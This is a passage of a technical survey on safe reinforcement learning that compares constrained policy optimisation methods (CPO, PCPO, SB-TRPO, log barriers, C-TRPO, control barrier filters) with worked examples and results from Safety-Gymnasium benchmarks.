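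3. If a step exists, the program computes the best one. When the cost limit binds, this step is proportional to F⁻¹(g − νh), where ν is a multiplier for the cost.
4. If none exists, CPO takes a recovery step along −F⁻¹h, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows and ignores the reward.
5. A backtracking line search then shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost and divergence meet their limits on the recorded data. By default, the SafePO library shortens it by a fifth each time and makes up to 15 attempts.

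CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, so past violations do not accumulate in it. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust-region steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle that extended beyond its safe area. The Lagrangian version roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost spiked. CPO quickly brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. In most of these tests the plotted cost included a safety margin, so the curves do not show how often the robot was in danger.

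The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but harder to implement.

### The worst-case violation

If the update has a solution and CPO solves it exactly, before any linear approximation, the cost of the new policy satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

The second term on the right is the largest possible violation. It grows with the square root of δ, so shrinking the trust region to a quarter of its size halves it. Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the old policy's cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² accounts for small changes in behaviour that lead the agent into different states, where further differences in cost add up over time.

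*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts this worst-case bound with Lagrangian methods, which have no bound on the violation during training. But the bound is very loose at ordinary settings. With SafePO's defaults, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows a violation of up to about 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε reaches about 0.07. When ε is 0.1, guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller.

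Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit, as long as the first one is. It adds a divergence penalty to the estimated cost, large enough to cover the worst possible error. At discount factors close to 1, this penalty is so large that training would be very slow. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region, which allows larger steps but also permits a bounded violation.

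### PCPO: improve first, then project

CPO weighs reward and cost together in one optimisation problem. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split it in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best reward step in the trust region, u, with no regard for cost. If the result breaks the linearised limit, PCPO moves it to the nearest point that doesn't:

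Δθ = u − max(0, (⟨h, u⟩ + C(πₖ) − d) / (hᵀL⁻¹h))·L⁻¹h

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. If L is the identity matrix, PCPO minimises the distance between the weights, and if L is F, it minimises the approximate divergence between the policies. The two versions can converge to different policies.

The earlier example with a reward gradient of (2, 1) and a cost gradient of (1, 0) shows how CPO and PCPO differ. Suppose F is the identity matrix and δ is 0.005, which limits steps in the trust region to a length of 0.1. The linear approximation then predicts these changes:

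| Current cost | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | PCPO: reward | PCPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | +0.224 | +0.089 | +0.224 | +0.089 |
| At the limit | +0.100 | 0 | +0.045 | 0 |
| 0.05 above the limit | −0.013 | −0.050 | −0.055 | −0.050 |
| 0.2 above the limit | −0.200 | −0.100 | −0.355 | −0.200 |

At the limit, PCPO gains less than half as much reward as CPO. Projection removes the unsafe part of PCPO's step, leaving a step of length 0.045, and PCPO does not use the rest of the trust region to increase reward.

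When the cost is 0.2 above the limit, no step in the trust region can remove all of the excess. CPO takes a recovery step that removes half of it. PCPO removes all of it in one step, but that step is 0.205 long, about twice what the trust region allows, so the estimates behind it are less reliable. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for PCPO reflects this. It has the same form as CPO's when the policy is feasible, but when the policy has excess cost b, δ becomes δ + b²/(2hᵀF⁻¹h). In the example this raises δ from 0.005 to 0.025.

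On two robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks, Yang and colleagues report that PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods, with about 15% more reward. Milosevic and colleagues, however, say that projection improves stability but limits reward even more than CPO does. The second row of the table shows one way projection can limit reward, although this effect evidently did not outweigh PCPO's advantages on those four tasks.

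### Why the guarantee weakens in practice

Milosevic and colleagues observe that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with unlimited data, but in practice tends to oscillate around the boundary and overshoot it by a lot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is near the boundary.

The noise can be large. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.6, more than a fifth of the usual limit of 25. CPO sets its target at the limit whenever crossing it would earn more reward. Because the errors fall in both directions, the true cost is then above the limit about half the time, as on the small problem. The line search doesn't prevent this, because it checks the new policy on the same recorded data.

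The linear approximation adds its own error, which *CSPO* bounds by a constant times the square of the step length, so halving a step cuts the bound to a quarter. The length of the shortest step back to the linearised boundary is the excess cost divided by the length of the cost gradient. If the excess is 0.05, a gradient of length 1 requires a step of 0.05, but a gradient of length 0.1 requires a step of 0.5. Corrections are therefore longest where the cost is nearly flat. *CSPO* describes aiming for the limit in a single update as too aggressive when gradients are noisy, so each of its updates is meant to remove only a fraction of the excess.

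Wagner and colleagues measured the approximation error in their own trust-region method, which uses the same approximations as CPO, by comparing predicted and actual changes in cost and divergence. The cost predictions were accurate, but the quadratic formula overestimated the divergence, which made the trust region stricter than necessary. They computed the predicted and actual changes from the same samples, so the comparison leaves out sampling noise. The results suggest that this noise may be a bigger problem than the approximations, at least with small steps.

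The first row of the table shows the remaining weakness. At 0.2 below the limit, CPO takes the same step as it would without a constraint, even though this raises the cost by 0.089. It therefore approaches the boundary without slowing down and has to stop there using a noisy estimate. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests that reaching the boundary too early may also make training more likely to end in a poor local optimum. Milosevic and colleagues propose C-TRPO, which changes the trust region so that the constraint acts earlier.

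Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. They trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added this probability to the cost. CPO then kept the combined cost within the limit, and the margin offset almost all of the approximation error in the true cost. The added probability also signalled a hazard before the agent reached it, which a cost of 0 or 1 does not do. How well the margin works depends on how accurately the model predicts unsafe states.

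### How a zero limit can trap CPO

With a limit of zero, CPO can fail even if every estimate is exact. Wagner and colleagues prove this with a two-state example. In a simple version, action a in the first state leads to the second state and earns a reward of 1, and action a in the second state incurs a cost of 1. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing a in the first and second states, the expected reward is p and the expected cost is pq. The best safe policy always chooses a in the first state and never in the second, for a reward of 1 and a cost of zero.

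Suppose training starts with p and q both at 0.5. The KL divergence becomes infinite if a new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy sometimes takes, so no policy in the trust region has p or q at exactly zero. The cost is therefore always positive, no update is feasible, and CPO takes a recovery step every time.

A recovery step never raises p, because raising it would increase the cost and use up part of the trust region. CPO drives the cost towards zero, but the reward can never exceed 0.5.

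The trap depends on the limit being zero. If the limit were 0.05, CPO would find feasible updates once pq was low enough, and could then raise p while lowering q.

Something similar seems to happen in larger problems. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient in a task where a simulated car earns reward by driving in a circle. Most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more to the gradient, so they left the reward unchanged or reduced it, as one would expect from an algorithm that spends much of its time in recovery. Videos of the trained agents show the car moving back and forth near the centre of the circle, where it is safe but earns little reward.

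### SB-TRPO: require only part of the possible cost reduction

As a remedy, Wagner and colleagues propose Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), which has no separate recovery phase. At each update, it computes the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, then searches for the highest reward among policies that achieve at least a fraction β of that reduction. This problem always has a solution, because the policy with the largest reduction qualifies. Setting β to 1 gives CPO with a zero cost limit, and the experiments mainly used 0.75.

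In the two-state example, with a small trust region and linear approximations, CPO's first recovery step might lower p by 0.02 and q by 0.04, which cuts the cost by about 0.03. SB-TRPO has to cut it by only 0.0225. The best update that does so raises p by about 0.004 and lowers q by about 0.049, so the policy becomes safer and earns more reward.

The practical algorithm does not solve this problem exactly, because the exact solution is often numerically fragile in large networks. It computes the best reward step and the best cost step separately and mixes them. If the reward step changes the cost by a and the cost step lowers it by b, the cost step gets a weight of

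μ = (a + βb) / (a + b)

or zero if the reward step already lowers the cost enough. This is the smallest weight that achieves the required reduction. In the example a is about 0.017 and b is 0.03, so μ is about 0.84, and the mixed step lowers p by 0.011 and q by 0.034. The shortcut therefore still loses some reward at first, though less than CPO. As q falls, the cost step relies less on lowering p, and with this trust region p starts to rise once q is down to about 0.1.

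### What the SB-TRPO theorems assume

The first theorem concerns the ideal update, which uses the true reward and cost of every policy in the trust region. With finitely many states and actions, the cost converges from any starting policy to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best value possible at that cost. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. The method always minimises cost, so it cannot aim for a chosen positive limit.

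The second theorem covers the mixed step but assumes exact gradients. Under that assumption, a short enough version of the step lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero. A short enough step also doesn't lower the reward if β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero, and the angle between the reward gradient and the best cost step is at most 90 degrees. The first update in the two-state example doesn't meet the angle condition, which is why p could fall. The theorem doesn't give the length of a short enough step, so the algorithm searches for one using recorded data.

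Neither theorem limits violations during training. SB-TRPO deliberately allows unsafe policies along the way, so CPO's bound, though loose, would be more useful to someone training a robot among people.

Wagner and colleagues also report results that depart from the theory. On the circle task, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, because the update ignores how far a safe policy is from the boundary. In tasks where the cost is 1 on contact with a hazard and 0 otherwise, the agent learns nothing from near misses, and none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They recommend adding a separate safeguard when the policy is in use.

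## Barrier functions: in the objective and on the action

A multiplier grows only after violations, and CPO takes full-length steps until one could reach the limit. Barrier methods act earlier, resisting more strongly as the system nears the limit from the safe side. The term covers two techniques: a log barrier, which modifies the training objective and needs only measured constraint values, and a control barrier function, which restricts each action and needs a model of how actions change the state.

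### A log barrier on the small problem

A log barrier method minimises the loss minus κ·log(d − C). The difference d − C is the slack, the distance from the current cost up to the limit, and κ is the strength of the barrier. With κ = 0.1, the small problem from the earlier sections becomes

minimise (x − 3)² − 0.1·log(1 − x)

The barrier pushes x away from the limit with a slope of 0.1/(1 − x), which is 0.1 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.9 and 10 at x = 0.99. The loss pulls the other way with a slope of about 4 near the limit. The two balance at x ≈ 0.975, where the loss is 4.10. The lowest loss possible without crossing the limit is 4, so the barrier accepts a slightly higher loss in return for a small safety margin.

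At the balance point, the barrier's slope, which is the barrier strength divided by the slack, is 4.05, close to the correct multiplier of 4. The slope therefore acts as a multiplier, and it reaches that value without needing any violations to increase it.

Weakening the barrier moves its optimum closer to the true solution. With κ = 0.01, the optimum is x ≈ 0.9975. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) show in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in convex problems, the loss at the barrier's optimum exceeds the best safe loss by at most κ times the number of constraints. For κ = 0.1 and one constraint, the bound is 0.1 and the actual gap is 0.099.

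A log barrier cannot be used with a limit of zero when costs are never negative, because the slack is then never positive and the logarithm is undefined for every policy. A designer who wants no violations would have to use a small positive limit, which permits occasional violations.

The barrier also fails if a step jumps over it. At x = 0.9 the gradient of the combined objective is −4.2 + 1 = −3.2, so a step of size 0.1 moves x to 1.22, where the logarithm is undefined. A program that computes only the gradient may not report an error. Beyond the limit, the barrier's gradient, 0.1/(1 − x), is negative, so the barrier pushes x further out, and the next step takes it to about 1.62.

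Starting further from the boundary doesn't help. With a step size of 0.1, x moves from 0 to 0.59 and then 1.05, almost the same path as without a barrier. The barrier determines where training would settle, but training can still cross the boundary on the way there if the step size is too large.

### How LB-SGD chooses a safe step

Usmanova and colleagues propose LB-SGD, which runs stochastic gradient descent on the log-barrier objective. At each iteration, it sets the step size to the smaller of two caps.

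One cap ensures that a step uses up at most half of the slack. It relies on a known upper bound M on the curvature of the constraint, and limits the length of the move to

slack / (2·|slope| + √(M·slack))

Here the slope is how fast the cost changes in the direction of the move. In the small problem, the constraint is a straight line with slope 1, so M is zero and the longest permitted move is half the slack.

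The other cap is needed because the barrier's slope changes so quickly near the limit that a gradient computed at one point is accurate only over a short distance. It limits the step size to one divided by an upper estimate of the curvature of the whole objective. At x = 0.9, the slack cap allows a move of 0.05 and the curvature cap allows 0.039. The smaller limit applies, so x moves to 0.939 instead of 1.22.

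When LB-SGD starts from x = 0, its cost regret is zero, but it approaches the solution slowly. The slack rule determines the first four steps, which take x to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. The curvature rule then takes over, and close to the solution each step covers only about an eighth of the remaining distance.

In reinforcement learning, the program has to estimate the slack from a batch of episodes. LB-SGD subtracts a margin from the measured slack, proportional to the noise in the measurement, and calculates the step from what is left. To cover a whole run, it divides the permitted probability of failure among all the steps and constraints. For a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps with one constraint, each step gets 0.001%. This increases the margin only from about 2.1 standard errors, the value for a single step, to about 3.4. Under the method's assumptions, there is then at least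 a 99% probability that every point the algorithm measures is feasible.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, extend this result to CMDPs. They prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the last policy comes close to the best possible reward, with an error that depends on how rich the policy class is. Many of the results for Lagrangian methods instead apply to an average over training.

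Staying safe during training takes a lot of data. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, so halving ε takes about 64 times as much data. For the same halving, a comparable method that controls only the average violation over training needs about 16 times as much. Much of the data is needed near the boundary, where the barrier term divides by a small and uncertain slack. Keeping the gradient equally accurate at half the slack takes 16 times as many episodes, according to Ni and Kamgarpour's bound.

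For a problem with one constraint, their full bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore shows that safe training is possible in principle, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning an experiment.

### What LB-SGD assumes

The most important assumption is that the designer already has a safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by a known positive amount. No method can avoid this assumption if every policy has to be safe, because the first policy runs before any learning. Some robots can safely stand still, but for a vehicle already in traffic, finding a safe policy may be most of the problem.

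LB-SGD also requires known upper bounds on the slope and curvature of the reward and cost, and a bound on the measurement noise. If the true curvature exceeds the assumed bound, the half-slack rule no longer guarantees a safe step.

Finally, from any point near the boundary, some direction must lead away from every nearby limit at a minimum rate. Two limits that push in opposite directions violate this condition. A single constraint also violates it where the cost gradient vanishes near the boundary, although Usmanova and colleagues treat the condition as automatically satisfied whenever there is only one constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this condition, the distance to the boundary can shrink exponentially as the barrier gets weaker, and the number of samples needed to stay safe becomes extremely high.

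Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD in Safety Gym under conditions that break some of these assumptions. Their agent learns a model of its environment from camera images, and its policy has about 588,400 weights. The agent estimates reward and cost from this imperfect model, so the estimates are biased and the noise assumptions do not hold.

To obtain a safe start, Usmanova and colleagues first trained each of three simulated robots to reach a large goal area, then made the area smaller and continued training. LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit after the change. An augmented Lagrangian method exceeded the limit, with the cost rising rapidly for all three robots while the method learned a new multiplier for the harder task. LB-SGD ended with slightly less reward, which the researchers attribute to more limited exploration.

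The experiment is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates some bias, although its safe starting policy came from earlier training in a simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour tested their version only in a gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time on a small grid. An older log-barrier method with a fixed step size also stayed safe there, but only after they tuned the step size by hand, which LB-SGD did not require.

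### C-TRPO: a barrier in the trust region

A log barrier in the objective moves the optimum slightly inside the limit. C-TRPO, the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose, avoids this by leaving the objective alone and putting the barrier into the definition of the trust region. It measures the distance between the old policy and a candidate as

KL divergence + β·(barrier divergence)

The barrier divergence depends on the fraction u of the slack that the candidate would use up. The log-barrier version is −log(1 − u) − u. This is 0 when the cost does not change, 0.19 when the candidate uses half of the slack and 1.40 when it uses 90%, and it grows without bound as u approaches 1. The divergence is infinite for any policy at or beyond the limit, so no trust region of finite size contains such a policy.

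With β = 1 and a trust region of size 0.01, a single update can use at most about 13% of the slack, however large the slack is. If every step on the small problem used that much, the barrier would slow x's approach to 1 but not stop it, and x would pass 0.975 at step 26.

In practice, the algorithm approximates the combined divergence by a quadratic, as CPO does with the KL divergence. The effect is to turn each update until it runs almost parallel to the boundary. The example from the section on projection shows how strong this is. The reward gradient is (2, 1), the cost gradient is (1, 0), and steps without a barrier can have a length of up to 0.1. With a log barrier and β = 1, the linear approximation predicts these changes:

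| Slack before the update | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | C-TRPO: reward | C-TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.224 | +0.089 | +0.173 | +0.058 |
| 0.2 | +0.224 | +0.089 | +0.107 | +0.007 |
| 0.05 | +0.187 | +0.050 | +0.100 | +0.0005 |

When the slack is 0.05, CPO uses all of it in one update, and any error in the cost estimate can then cause a violation. C-TRPO uses 1% of the slack and still gets more than half of the reward.

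If C-TRPO started from a safe policy, computed the divergence exactly and found the best policy in the trust region, it would always stay in the safe set. But the exact divergence depends on the expected costs of both the current and the candidate policy, and C-TRPO, like CPO, can only estimate these costs from the current policy's episodes.

Errors in the slack matter most near the limit. In the example from the section on projection, the average cost of 20 episodes had a standard error of 5.6. At that noise level, a policy whose true cost is 3 below the limit appears to violate it in about 30% of batches, and one whose true cost is 3 above the limit appears safe just as often, which puts the barrier in the wrong place.

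Once the measured cost exceeds the limit, the barrier is undefined, and C-TRPO switches to recovery steps like CPO's. To avoid getting stuck at the boundary, it resumes normal updates only once the cost has fallen below a chosen fraction of the limit, 80% in the experiments.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of C-TRPO, in which the policy changes continuously and gradients are exact, stays safe throughout training. For the practical algorithm they prove only a worst-case bound, of the same kind as CPO's and at least as tight. Their experiments also use a gentler barrier, based on x·log x, whose curvature grows in inverse proportion to the slack rather than to the slack squared. C-TRPO had less cost regret than CPO in their benchmarks, but users should expect some violations.

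### Control barrier functions: limiting each action

A control barrier function assigns a number B(s) to each state s, positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, B can be the distance to the wall. The function must also satisfy a condition on change over time. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use the form for systems that act in separate time steps:

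B(next state) ≥ (1 − ρ)·B(current state)

The decay rate ρ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining distance that one step may use up. If B is at least zero now and the condition holds at every step, B never becomes negative.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and the decay rate is 0.2. After the next step it must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m away, so it may move at most 0.1 m towards the wall. The step after that may cover 0.08 m, and the next 0.064 m. If the robot always takes the longest permitted step, it is still about 5 cm from the wall after ten steps. A lower decay rate makes it slow down earlier, and a rate of 1 would let it reach the wall in a single step.

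A safety filter enforces this condition on a policy that may know nothing about it. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose a to minimise ‖a − a_policy‖²

subject to B(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − ρ)·B(s)

Here f is a model that predicts the next state. The filter leaves the proposed action alone if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. If the robot proposes to move 0.3 m towards the wall and 0.2 m along it, the filter reduces the movement towards the wall to 0.1 m and keeps the movement along it. This is a projection like PCPO's, except that it corrects a single action instead of a change to the whole policy.

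A control barrier function's condition applies at every step, so it is stronger than a limit on average cost. If the model is exact and the robot starts in a safe state, no episode contains a violation. The control barrier function can therefore enforce a limit of zero, which a log barrier cannot express.

The guarantee holds only if B is chosen so that every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Distance to the wall is not enough for a robot with momentum. A robot moving towards the wall at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so at 0.3 m it will hit the wall even though the distance is still positive. A valid barrier must also account for speed. Like a cost function, B does not protect against hazards it leaves out.

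### CBF-RL: what remains when the filter comes off

Running a filter on a real robot takes computing time at every step and requires a good estimate of the robot's state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *CBF-RL* whether a policy could learn safe behaviour from a filter during training and then work without it.

Their method changes training in two ways. A filter corrects unsafe actions before the simulator carries them out, and an extra reward term discourages the policy from proposing such actions in the first place:

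r_barrier = min(m, 0) + exp(−‖a_policy − a_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here m is the margin by which the proposed action satisfies the barrier condition, and it is negative if the action violates the condition. The rest of the formula is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by the constant σ. The whole term is a fixed penalty, so choosing its weight still takes judgement. In the navigation experiments the weight was 100, while the penalty for a collision was 1.

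Yang and colleagues replace the filter's condition with a linear approximation, which has an exact formula for the corrected action, so that they can run 4,096 simulated environments in parallel. They prove that the approximation error approaches zero as the time step shrinks, but at any finite time step their bound allows B to fall slightly below zero. For a flat wall the error is zero, because the distance changes in exact proportion to the move.

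They compared four ways of training an agent to reach a goal on a flat surface with randomly placed obstacles. Success is the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the agent reached its goal:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

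The agent trained only behind a filter did worse without it than an agent trained with no safety method. The likely reason is that the unfiltered agent lost reward when it hit obstacles in training, whereas the filtered agent could propose to drive into an obstacle and carry on unharmed.

Adding the barrier reward prevented most of this decline, but the failure rate still rose from 1.0% with the filter to 7.3% without it. That increase would matter a great deal if each failure damaged a robot.

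The barrier reward also accounts for most of the safety that remained. An agent trained with that reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of environments, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points is within the noise of a test of this size. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when the designers added random disturbances to the agent's motion in both training and testing. Without a filter at test time, the agent trained with both methods succeeded in 91.7% of these environments, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the barrier reward alone. Filtering also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

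Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation and ran it in the real world without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, whereas it caught its feet on them when using a policy trained without the barrier terms. These trials are demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

### Does a filter hold back learning?

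A common objection to filters is that they interfere with learning, because an agent that cannot try unsafe actions explores less and may miss better behaviour. Yang and colleagues make this argument about policies that learn only behind a filter. A policy that does not account for the filter may also keep choosing actions that the filter overrides, which can make a robot jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set.

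*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter does not reduce long-run performance. The theorem applies to problems in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. The largest safe set contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action might take the agent out of this set.

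In this argument, the filter is part of the environment. It ensures that only safe actions reach the real system, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent can therefore do as well as the best safe policy, but no better. Because the filter doesn't change over time, the filtered environment is still an ordinary one. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary environments will also do so here.

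The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The filter must be perfect in both directions, blocking every action that leaves the largest safe set and no others.
- Every training episode must start inside that set.
- The same filter must stay in place when the policy is in use.
- The learning algorithm must converge, which the theorem takes as given. It says nothing about how long convergence takes.

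An ordinary control barrier function usually does not meet the first assumption. In the wall example, if the robot can stop instantly and move fast enough, a perfect filter would let it move to within 1 cm of the wall in one step. With a barrier function whose decay rate is 0.2, the same approach takes 18 steps. If the task involves working close to the wall, the best policy behind this barrier function gets less reward than the best safe policy. The theorem covers only policies that keep their filter, so it does not contradict the results of *CBF-RL*, where performance collapsed after the designers removed the filter.

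Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and five random seeds. Perfect filters require too much computation for systems with many dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. A filter that relied directly on a network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods without a filter. A second filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then trying to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations on either task.

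Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the task where driving fastest means passing close to a wall, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned faster, presumably because it spent less time on crashes. These results count against the claim that filters always hinder learning. But the count of zero violations excludes any that occurred before the filter existed, and Oh and colleagues trained its fallback policy beforehand in a simulator. The car can also always reach safety by stopping, which an aircraft cannot do.

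### Stalled learning behind a filter

Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC with the filter as part of the environment, the arrangement the theorem supports, but learning stalled completely in 4 of 10 runs.

The cause is action aliasing, in which the filter turns many proposals into the same action. At 0.5 m from the wall, proposals to move 0.15 m, 0.3 m and 0.5 m all become a move of 0.1 m. They all earn the same reward, so the critic, the network that predicts each proposal's future reward, becomes flat. SAC improves its policy by following the critic's slope. Where the slope is zero, this update does not move the policy back towards proposals that the filter leaves unchanged.

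This does not refute the theorem, which assumes that the algorithm will find the best policy. That policy still exists behind the filter, but the algorithm fails to find it. A developer needs the policy to exist and the algorithm to find it.

A penalty proportional to the filter's corrections removed the stalls, because a proposal of 0.5 m then scores worse than one of 0.15 m. In principle this penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected action, which has the same effect on the environment. Training the critic on the corrected actions instead of the proposals did not prevent the stalls. The barrier reward in *CBF-RL* contains a similar penalty, and aliasing may partly explain why the agent trained only behind a filter did so badly without the filter.

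### When the filter's model is wrong

Kushwaha and Biron also report a problem with safety itself. A filter is only as good as the model it uses to predict the next state, and in most learning problems the designer has to estimate that model from data. They used a Koopman model, which describes a complicated system by a larger set of quantities that change approximately linearly. The linear form keeps the filter's optimisation problem small.

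Because such a model is inexact, the usual design adds a margin to the barrier condition, large enough to cover the prediction error in 95% of cases. Kushwaha and Biron confirmed that the margin achieved this coverage for the policy that had collected the data. For policies trained afterwards, coverage fell as low as 3% on simulated quadrotors and 0.2% on a simulated running robot.

They traced the failure to data with too little variety. The data-collection policy had chosen almost the same action each time in a given state, with only a little random noise, so about 97% of the variation in its actions was predictable from the state. The fitting procedure could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state. In one quadrotor model, the estimated effect of a motor on vertical speed had the wrong sign. The model still made good predictions as long as the quadrotor flew as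 it had during data collection, but training is meant to change how it flies.

Collecting data with much more random variation in the actions restored coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Recalculating the margin from new data, without improving the model, also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors were no longer strong enough to satisfy the condition for the altitude limits.

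Because a filter is separate from the policy's weights, further training cannot erase it, and it corrects actions for as long as someone keeps it running. But a retrained policy may visit states and choose actions for which the filter's model is wrong, so anyone who retrains a policy behind a learned filter should test the filter again.

Low coverage does not always lead to violations, because a large prediction error is harmless far from the boundary. Kushwaha and Biron therefore test the policy and filter together. They choose a list of possible margins in advance, run new episodes with each one in a set order, and use an exact binomial test to bound the probability that an episode is unsafe. The bound requires no assumptions about the model, but it applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. For a single margin, 59 episodes without a violation are enough to show with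 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of episodes are unsafe, and 299 are enough for 1%.

With these changes, no episode on six control tasks violated a constraint that the filter covered. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed the test on their own and 114 passed with the filter added.

The approach worked less well where the actuators were weak relative to the margin. Kushwaha and Biron suggest checking this before training by comparing the margin with the largest change in B that the actuators can produce in one step. They treat a ratio of change to margin below 2 as a warning. In two navigation tasks, the filter succeeded at a ratio of 1.38 and failed at 0.91. In walking and running tasks, the robots still exceeded a speed limit in up to 2.4% of time steps with the filter on, and they lost most of their reward when the margin was large enough to pass the test.

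## How the methods compare on the same safe reinforcement learning tasks

A fair comparison of constraint methods needs the same tasks, limit and measures. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym into a larger set of simulated robot tasks for this purpose. Milosevic and colleagues used it to test their own methods against older ones, as did Wagner and colleagues, but the two studies used different limits and measures. C-TRPO does well in one study and badly in the other.

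### What the robots do and what counts as a cost

The simplest robot, Point, turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat surface. Car has two driven wheels and steers by coordinating them. Racecar steers like a real car, and Doggo and Ant walk on four legs. In Goal tasks the robot travels to a series of target positions, in Push tasks it moves a box to them, in Button tasks it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Circle tasks it drives around a circle. The separate Velocity tasks use simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers, which earn reward by moving forwards. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level, and level 2 has the most hazards.

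The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar, displaces a fragile vase or crosses a wall from the safe side. In the Velocity tasks, it incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

The reward favours unsafe behaviour in each case. In Goal tasks, the agent earns reward for getting closer to the target. Driving through a hazard does not reduce that reward, and the shortest route is often unsafe. In Circle tasks, the reward rises with speed and is highest along the edge of the circle, part of which lies beyond the walls. In Velocity tasks, the agent earns more by exceeding the speed limit.

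To measure how strongly the loss favours crossing the boundary, Ji and colleagues trained PPO, which does not use the cost, on 26 tasks. It exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all of them, with an average cost of about 48 on PointGoal1 and about 960 on the Velocity task for Ant.

The amount of reward lost for safety also varied by task. On the Velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. On CarButton1, none of the eight constrained methods earned more than 8% of PPO's reward, and six still exceeded the cost limit.

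### Violations during training: the C-TRPO comparison

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four Velocity tasks and four navigation tasks. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds. They recorded the reward and cost of the final policy, and the cost regret.

Averaged over all tasks, C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading algorithms and finished within the cost limit, while CPO finished above it. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with trust-region steps, also finished within the limit but had much more regret because its cost oscillated during training. FOCOPS and CUP, which replace CPO's calculations with simpler gradient steps, also had high rewards and high regret. P3O, which penalises violations with a weight that the designer sets, had the lowest regret, but its final cost was well below the limit and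 it earned less reward.

Ji and colleagues saw a similar difference in oscillation in their runs. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results of Milosevic and colleagues for one navigation task and one Velocity task:

| Algorithm | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: final cost | PointGoal: cost regret | AntVelocity: reward | AntVelocity: final cost | AntVelocity: cost regret |
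|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 |
| CPO | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 |
| PCPO | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 | 1,710 | 17.7 | 251 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 | 28.4 | 4,095 | 3,002 | 20.8 | 2,774 |
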